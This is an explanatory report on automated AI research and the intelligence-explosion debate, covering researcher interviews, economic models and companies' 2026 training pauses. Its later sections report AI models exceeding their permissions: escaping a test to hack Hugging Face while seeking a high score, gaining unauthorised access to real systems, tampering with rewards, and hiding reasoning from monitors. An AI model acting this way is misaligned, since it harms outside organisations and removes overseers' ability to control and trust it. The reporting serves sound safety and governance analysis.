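Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes. Seven were from frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics ranging from doctoral students to professors, and five came from a start-up, big technology companies and non-profits. The interviewers found seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops on related topics and ten through contacts and recommendations. They looked for people who disagreed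 with one another, but nearly everyone they approached had some connection to the subject. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but because of how they were chosen, that share may not hold for AI researchers in general.

The interviews are more useful for understanding researchers' reasons. Eighteen researchers worried that automated research would amplify every other danger from AI by speeding up progress in general. Seventeen feared that development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Six raised the concentration of power as a concern, and one of these thought that whoever got there first might control the future of AI permanently. Six, including a professor in China, were afraid of becoming irrelevant themselves.

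Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. The totals imply that at least 11 people called the risk severe while doubting part of the case for an explosion. By contrast, the 2009 AAAI panel had treated doubt about an explosion as reassuring.

The counts are rough. Severin Field devised the categories alone, and nobody else coded the transcripts to check his judgement. The team used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to classify the transcripts for the figures that sort interviewees by opinion, although Anthropic researchers were among those interviewed. Some totals are also hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use. According to the results section, half of the 20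 who clearly addressed the matter expected companies to keep such systems internal.

### Company researchers and academics

The sharpest disagreement was between researchers at frontier AI companies and those at universities. Everyone interviewed from a frontier company reported regular discussions at work about recursive self-improvement, and some said their leaders encouraged these. Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement of existing systems. Academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance.

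The exceptions on each side were a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student and a company researcher who expected gradual change rather than sudden success.

Company researchers thought they were better informed. One recalled that every two years people had argued that progress would not continue, and that the arguments had "just turned out to be false". Sceptics pointed out that companies answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Interviewees at the companies also mentioned that strong believers tend to leave universities for the frontier companies, which would create a divide even if nobody learned anything there. The interviews can't separate these explanations. Events have supported the company researchers' prediction that AI would soon do a large share of their companies' programming, but that is a smaller claim than an intelligence explosion.

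The divide also affects how to read the large surveys. Of the 2016 respondents, 82% worked in academia. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that academics were more likely than others to answer its 2019 survey of conference authors. If academics are generally more sceptical, these surveys understate how seriously people at the companies take automated research. The surveys may also be biased the other way, because people who have thought more about AI risk may be more likely to answer, and in 2023 those who had done so gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. But only about one respondent in ten had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so they did not dominate the sample.

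### The cost of raising the subject

Reputation was one reason for the academics' silence. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the idea circulated freely in Silicon Valley. A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A company researcher had the impression, from outside academia, that academics felt they couldn't talk about the subject for fear of losing funding.

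Three remarks alone would be thin evidence, but the AAAI's 2025 report gives a similar account from inside the profession. Its chapter on ethics and safety attributes researchers' caution to the field's history of overpromising. Many machine learning researchers even avoided calling their own work "artificial intelligence". AI researchers learned not to speculate about the future, which left that to philosophers such as Bostrom. This fits Donald Michie's trouble over funding in 1972 and the AAAI panel's eagerness to reassure the public in 2009.

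Fear of ridicule can't be the whole explanation. The 2016 survey was confidential, so respondents risked nothing by calling Russell's problem urgent, and most still thought other work was more valuable. Many researchers seem to have kept quiet because they believed it was too early to work on the problem. The fear and the belief probably reinforced each other, because a subject that could damage a career attracted few people who could have shown that it wasn't too early.

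The interviews suggest the taboo varied by place. A professor from China said people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away or impossible, and that Chinese companies cared mainly about useful products. European interviewees described similar scepticism. These impressions come from a handful of people, and they seem somewhat at odds with the fact that senior Chinese scientists helped draft the Beijing red line on self-improvement.

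### Red lines and transparency

The interviewers asked whether there were red lines that automated research should not cross, and participants disagreed. Even supporters saw practical difficulties. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger it is meant to catch. For example, a government could forbid any system that scores above a certain mark on a test of AI research, but that rule might ban a harmless system and allow a dangerous one. A vaguer line, such as "autonomous self-improvement", covers the danger but gives an inspector nothing to measure. One company researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare".

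Researchers also disagreed about the timing of red lines. One researcher who had left a frontier company thought that a red line set too early could hold back useful work, while one set too late would be useless when people needed it. A current company researcher predicted that AI might pass any threshold chosen now without much happening, which would make the rule look silly. But a former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A company would find it hard to argue its way around such a crude limit.

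Sceptics often preferred transparency, suggesting that companies report how far they have automated their research and let outsiders see which systems they use internally. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all interviewees favoured such measures, but they don't give a count. In their results, they identify five who clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked directly. The two findings are compatible, since a person may want both reporting and fixed limits.

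Other evidence points to wide support for outside scrutiny. In 2023 *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 proposed practices for the companies. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model and let third parties audit it. On average, though, respondents agreed with all 50 practices, so it is hard to tell which ones they would insist on if a company objected to the cost.

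## The scientific argument over an AI-driven acceleration of AI research, 2025 to 2026

In 2015, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz noted that nobody had formally examined the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 2025 and 2026, a few economists, philosophers and computer scientists tried to calculate whether automated AI research could set one off.

On 28 September 2026, a University of Cambridge programme on AI science and policy published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors included Horvitz, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel that doubted such an explosion in 2009, and Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, who had sat on that panel. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark were also authors. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for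 action may close*.

Chan and colleagues consider the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, though consistent with an explosion. They do not predict one, but they argue that the stakes justify preparing now.

### How the feedback loop would work

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, because a company can put a better algorithm to use almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years to design and manufacture. The loop has four steps:

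1. AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, so a company's effective research workforce grows.
2. This larger workforce finds better algorithms, training data and code.
3. The improvements make the next AI systems more capable, or let the same chips run more copies of them.
4. The company sets the new systems to work on research, and the cycle starts again.

Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves. Faster chips, for instance, ran better chip-design tools, but people still did most of the designing. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it does a growing share of the research, so each advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next.

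Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that AI systems used in one set of tests, on research tasks that ran for up to eight hours. It assumes that systems as good as top human experts would cost no more to run than today's do, and it counts computing power that OpenAI needs for its customers.

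The first step is already under way. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### The returns to research effort

Whether the loop speeds up, even as good ideas become harder to find, depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, or *r*. Doubling the total amount of research ever done multiplies software quality by 2ʳ, so quality doubles when *r* is 1 and quadruples when *r* is 2.

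Suppose that AI does all the research, and that the number of automated researchers grows in proportion to software quality. Each doubling of total research requires twice as much work as the one before, but the workforce is 2ʳ times as large, so the doubling takes 2 ÷ 2ʳ, or 2¹⁻ʳ, times as long. If *r* is 1.5, the workforce becomes 2.83 times as large and the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, the workforce becomes 1.62 times as large and the next doubling takes 1.23 times as long.

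If the first doubling takes a year, the next four go like this:

| Doubling of total research | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 22.4 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |

In the last column, AI is still improving AI, but progress gradually slows. In the first column, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out must slow the doublings before then. Good's 1965 argument assumed, in effect, that *r* is above 1.

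Chan and colleagues took their values of *r* from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9.

Chan and colleagues turn these into a forecast using two averages from the same source, λ for how much a larger workforce speeds up progress and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the ratio *r* = λ/β is about 1.39. Under the formula above, each doubling then takes 0.77 times as long as the last. The paper's supplement gives 0.76 because it tracks doublings of software quality, whereas the formula tracks doublings of research effort.

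Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues find that, starting from this pace, nine doublings would take about 17 months if each took 76% as long as the one before. Progress would then be slightly more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

This forecast assumes that AI has already automated all the research, that *r* stays constant, and that neither computing power nor data runs short. It also assumes that every gain in software quality proportionally increases the effective number of researchers. Starting from today's pace is a cautious choice, because a company might have millions of automated researchers from the first day.

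The value of λ is more questionable. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and Chan and colleagues themselves list duplication among the obstacles. Keeping *r* at 1.39 but setting λ to 1 lengthens the time to a tenfold speed-up from about 17 months to about 23. That is still very fast, so the conclusion depends much more on whether *r* exceeds 1.

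### Weaknesses in the estimates of *r*

The intervals around the central estimates are wide. On the model's assumptions, there is a 90% chance that *r* lies between 0.73 and 2.09 in one of the three fields, 0.38 and 2.71 in another, and 1.07 and 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models excludes a process that runs down.

Ho and Whitfill also acknowledge limits in their data. They measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas that one field borrows from another. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", a technique that came largely from work on computer vision. They had only an average rate of improvement for software quality, so they had to assume steady progress.

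Ho and Whitfill's estimates have a more serious problem when applied to an explosion driven by software alone. They use the number of papers as a proxy for all research effort, both computer experiments and human thought. In Chan and colleagues' scenario, the thinking expands enormously while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input at AI companies. On a standard model in which computing power and thinking can partly replace each other, they would have to divide their estimates of *r* by three, "which puts them all below 1". Chan and colleagues discuss computing power as a separate obstacle, but their forecast of 17 months uses the uncorrected figures.

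Other biases have the opposite effect. Most estimates of *r* leave out both improvements made after a model's main training and better tools for the model to use. Counting researchers may also undervalue talent, since many mediocre scientists may be unable to do what one exceptional scientist can.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from this last point. The usual models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by the tasks that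 only people can do, while a company that improves only capability has to spread a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks.

The central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, just above the threshold. In simulations that drew each uncertain quantity at random, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. That figure reflects how little anyone knows, and it is probably too high, since Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would help most, but published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

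### Whether thinking can replace computing power

If a company had a million brilliant automated researchers but no more chips than before, the researchers might have to wait for computers to test their ideas, or they might design better experiments and need fewer computers. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough research labor can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually limits progress however much labor the company adds.

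Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing can substitute for labour in AI research, using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee. In a simple model, this implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means an intelligence explosion remains possible.

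But the companies' models were also growing, which made experiments at close to full scale more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated the elasticity at about zero. If that is right, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing. An explosion could then occur only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, in which case human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

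Both results are uncertain. The study has only 27 observations, one for each company and year. No company published its spending on research computing, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

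The most important question is whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Researchers already use small training runs to predict how a large model will perform, and automated researchers might get better at it. But Josephson (2025) found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to discover and test. Chan and colleagues rightly conclude that the question needs more data, and while it remains open, it is hard to give much weight to a forecast that leaves out computing power.

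Limited computing power would also not necessarily prevent a dramatic acceleration. The economic formula in the blog post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* implies, at one plausible setting, that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about 12 days.

### Data, stubborn tasks and slow training runs

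Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace. AI companies have partly avoided this limit in mathematics and programming by having models learn from their own successful attempts. This method suits AI research fairly well, because a system can change training code and soon measure whether the change helped. It works less well in biology, where laboratory experiments are slow and often give unclear results. An explosion might therefore produce systems that are superhuman at software long before medicine.

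There is less evidence about tasks that resist automation. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times faster, and further acceleration would depend on shrinking the remaining tenth. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation could trigger an explosion even if such tasks remain, but they know of no data on which tasks will resist automation. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot is very productive on the low branches, but the overall harvest then depends on how much fruit it can't reach.

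The last obstacle is the time it takes to train a model, which can be three months or more for a large training run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so the delay might keep shrinking. Companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

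In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the time needed to go once round the loop of self-improvement the generation time. Most models treat improvement as continuous, which allows infinitely many doublings within a few years. In reality, a company has to build one system before that system can help with the next. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of generations can fit into any finite period, so progress can't become infinite however large each step is.

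Ord thinks an explosion is possible, and that a plausible one would go through several phases. Growth would speed up as machines replaced people and generations got shorter, settle at a steady but much faster rate once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off near some physical or technical limit. The middle phases might still seem explosive to people living through them.

His analysis does suggest a test for the 17-month forecast. The ninth doubling in that calculation takes about two weeks, far less than a large training run does now. To keep to the schedule, a company would have to gain several doublings from each new model, get most of its progress from changes to existing models, or find a way to train much faster. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much such workarounds can help. Ord wants governments to consider making companies report their generation times,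 which would at least show whether those times are falling.

### Has research sped up yet?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a system can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It calls this the system's time horizon. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, in early 2028. Chan and colleagues extrapolated from earlier METR data and tentatively expected AI to automate research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

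A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean faster research. Ord compares the horizon to an engineer's measure of how long a machine runs before it fails. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested, mostly software tasks, but could still lack the creativity to think of a new kind of model.

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on a new model, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

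Seven weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He seems to have meant only that AI systems help scientists to design, train and debug their successors. Two METR researchers who worked on the economics of the subject with seven other economists stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. In notes published in July (METR, 2026), they explained that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to a process that runs without people.

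Both of DeepMind's statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI may have to contribute more and more just to keep progress at its old pace, and a steady trend would then hide a large contribution from AI. Chan and colleagues would also expect a steady trend at this stage, since they think the productivity gains from automation are probably approaching the level needed for an explosion but have not yet reached it. DeepMind's finding is better evidence against the simpler idea that a company whose AI writes most of its code must already be advancing much faster.

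Data from OpenAI, by contrast, suggest that progress has sped up. In November the company published a record of how well its base models predict unseen text from its own code. METR calculated from it that prediction errors had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Prediction error measures the results of research more directly than a time horizon does, but the data cover only one company and one kind of text, and they don't show that automated researchers caused the faster fall.

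The METR researchers considered the ways an acceleration might stall, including shortages of data, chips and experiments. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and wrote in METR's notes that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### The sceptics of 2026

The day before Chan and colleagues published their paper, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued against a fast takeoff in his essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, had argued earlier, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, that AI was becoming reliable at many tasks but not becoming intelligent enough at any of them to transform a whole field. Mathematics is now a counterexample, since AI systems have proved famous conjectures. But a proof is easy to check, and Lambert's view may hold up better in fields where success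 is harder to judge.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a related argument in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" in November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They also expect that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how soon AI affects the world.

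The gap matters for the feedback loop because AI research contains both kinds of work. A system can check whether a change made training faster, but deciding which line of research deserves a year of effort is open-ended. If AI stays weak at such decisions, they will limit the whole process.

Their point about organisations, like Rodney Brooks's about slow adoption, is less relevant to whether an explosion can happen, because an AI company can use its own systems at once. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology in general very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Slow adoption would also delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. A virus designed with AI would spread by itself, whereas people would have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

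### Three priorities, and how governments might abuse them

Chan and colleagues also worry about power, because existing checks on governments and companies work only while nobody can vastly out-think everyone else. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might threaten to attack first to prevent this. Later, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep control.

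The first of their three priorities for policymakers is to find out what is happening inside the companies. Companies could report how much of their research AI performs, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and automated researchers. The spending figures would help economists estimate *r*. Governments could also place independent supervisors inside certain companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

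The second is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could allow development to continue only if safety measures are adequate, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could prepare to pause particular research workloads in data centres and require companies to test some systems on networks cut off from the internet. They could also pay for work the market neglects, such as safety research, and negotiate agreements with other countries. Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to consider these measures and do not call for an immediate halt.

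The third is to prepare society to adapt. This includes emergency plans, better defences against biological threats, and AI tools that help courts, legislatures and citizens monitor the executive. Chan and colleagues want governments to start early, because normal policymaking would be too slow once an explosion had begun.

They warn that the powers they propose could do harm. Slowing research might delay medical cures by years, and a government could use badly designed powers against every company except one it favoured. During an intelligence explosion, unlike in an ordinary industry, a few months' head start might be enough to put that company permanently ahead. Reporting requirements carry less of this risk than a power to pause research, although a government could still pass what it learned to a favoured company.

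## AI companies' warnings and training pauses in 2026

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who co-wrote the Cambridge paper on intelligence explosions, help run companies that might cause one. During 2026 both companies asked for ways to slow AI development. That summer, each paused part of its training after its models broke into other organisations' computers, then resumed building stronger models.

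### Anthropic drops one pledge and makes another

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever it couldn't meet its own safety standards for them. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) describes this as a pledge to halt development if the company failed to control its models' risks. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors carried on.

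The old promise had applied regardless of what other companies did. On 4 June, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Clark wrote that the company would expect to pause only if its rivals did too. Most of the piece is about how much of Anthropic's research Claude could already do.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic also tests each model it releases by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude's average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Because Claude did not choose the goal or the scoring method, the test measures how well it carries out research, not how well it directs research.

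To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a bad decision. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It judged the best model's suggestion better 64% of the time in April, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. Anthropic reported in a footnote that when it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The 20% figure is a better guide to how much Claude still had to improve, because a system that replaces researchers has to match their good decisions as well as avoid their bad ones.

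Favaro and Clark wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but might come before most institutions were ready. They thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and there were systems to check that they had.

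Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a joint pause would be hard to arrange. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are also much easier to hide than missile silos. Countries have built inspection systems for other technologies, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but these took decades, and Favaro and Clark didn't think there was that much time. A single laboratory could pause at once, but they thought this would accomplish much less, because it "would change who the front-runner is" and little else.

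Anthropic wanted the means to pause but wasn't yet asking anyone to use them. Some press coverage made this request sound stronger than it was. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. Quartz (2026) reported more accurately that Anthropic had stopped short of calling for an immediate pause by any one company.

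The post appeared days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", meaning advertising its products by calling them dangerously good. Marketing could explain the charts of Claude's rising abilities, but it explains less well why a company would tell future investors that its main product might have to stop improving. The more serious weakness is that Anthropic's new promise requires nothing of the company until somebody builds the verification system, which Anthropic said it would work on.

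OpenAI took a similar position within days. Sam Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. They expected AI systems doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published a policy essay together with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models.

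### The Hugging Face break-in and the employees' request

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable, unreleased research model. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI then shut down the research model and blocked its own researchers from using it.

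In August METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI would score them. Redwood Research, another outside group, also concluded that they were seeking a high score and were not pursuing a longer-term plan. That is less sinister than trying to escape, but it resembles the machine Norbert Wiener described in 1960, which pursues the goal its makers gave it by means they never wanted.

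The break-in is also relevant to self-improvement, because a company that can't keep its models inside a test has little reason to trust them to design the next ones. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a non-profit on AI risk, told Nolan it would be "insane" to hand self-improvement over to a system that wasn't clearly aligned with its developers' intentions.

On 28 July employees of the frontier AI companies published their joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Their single request was for the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier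 of automated AI development".

There were 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* the day after it came out. By 19 September *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386. Many of the signatories had a lot of influence over what their companies did:

- From Anthropic, Dario Amodei signed with several of his co-founders, including Kaplan and Clark.
- From OpenAI, Pachocki and the chief research officer, Mark Chen.
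- From Google, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Anca Dragan, who leads work on safety and alignment.
- From Meta, Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of its AI division.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

The signatories supported the same request but held different views. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the ability to pause later. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world was in a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, supported the request but warned that a bad version could make things worse.

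Unlike most signatories of the 2023 pause letter, these employees worked for the companies training the models, but they did not ask anyone to stop training. Although they gave up nothing by signing, they made it much harder for their employers to dismiss concerns about automated research as coming only from outsiders.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in August

Three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had slowed model development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the break-in and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI thought Astra might belong in "Critical", the top category of its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ranks dangerous abilities. The company had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls.

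The pauses were mostly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. They differed in scope and length:

- OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August.
- Right after the break-in, it stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It restarted these one at a time, once it judged each to be safe.
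- Many jobs involving Astra remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. Safety research went first.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs, partly to check how the models behaved before starting the big one. It also began monitoring models much more closely. If its software flags what looks like a serious breach, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are supposed to stop the job. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored, which is a substantial commitment for a company short of chips.

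Anthropic described its own pause on 31 August. It had reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during another test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on poor security and two faults in the models. The models kept believing their surroundings were simulated despite evidence to the contrary, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

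Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause applied only to reinforcement learning in the training environments Anthropic considered higher-risk. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of this work, with new software to catch models trying to escape. Some environments remained closed until staff had checked them by hand or the software had improved.

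In April, before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic froze changes for about a month to the training environments it used in production and rebuilt the system. Its teams had been producing environments faster than they could check them, and models were learning to cheat in the faulty ones. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could win by cheating.

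Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that invited cheating, to find out how cheating would affect it. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked the computers of imaginary companies and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved far less. The experiment is good evidence that careless training can produce dangerous behaviour and that spending a month repairing environments is worthwhile. Anthropic admitted that its repairs were imperfect because some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

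Pausing to repair faults makes sense for a company whatever its rivals do, because the faults also make its products worse. Slowing down so that society can catch up is different. Anthropic drew roughly this distinction, between a company putting safety ahead of speed and a whole industry coordinating its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". In August each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, and outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of what it had done.

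### The appeals of September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later, Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*, an essay about slowing down (Pachocki, 2026). He strongly expected, based on OpenAI's internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He also thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

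Pachocki's most specific reason was that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour. The models write out their reasoning before they act, and staff and monitoring software can read it. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what the models write there, so that they have no incentive to hide a bad plan. Pachocki wrote that the models now mix this reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. He added that they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. If he is right, OpenAI is becoming less able to monitor its models' reasoning while it gives them more of the research to do.

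Pachocki wanted governments to turn companies' voluntary safety policies into required standards for continued development, enforced by auditors, agencies or international bodies. Until then, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also went beyond Anthropic's conditional offer in June by saying that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, though he didn't say what would make it necessary.

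Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September, after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

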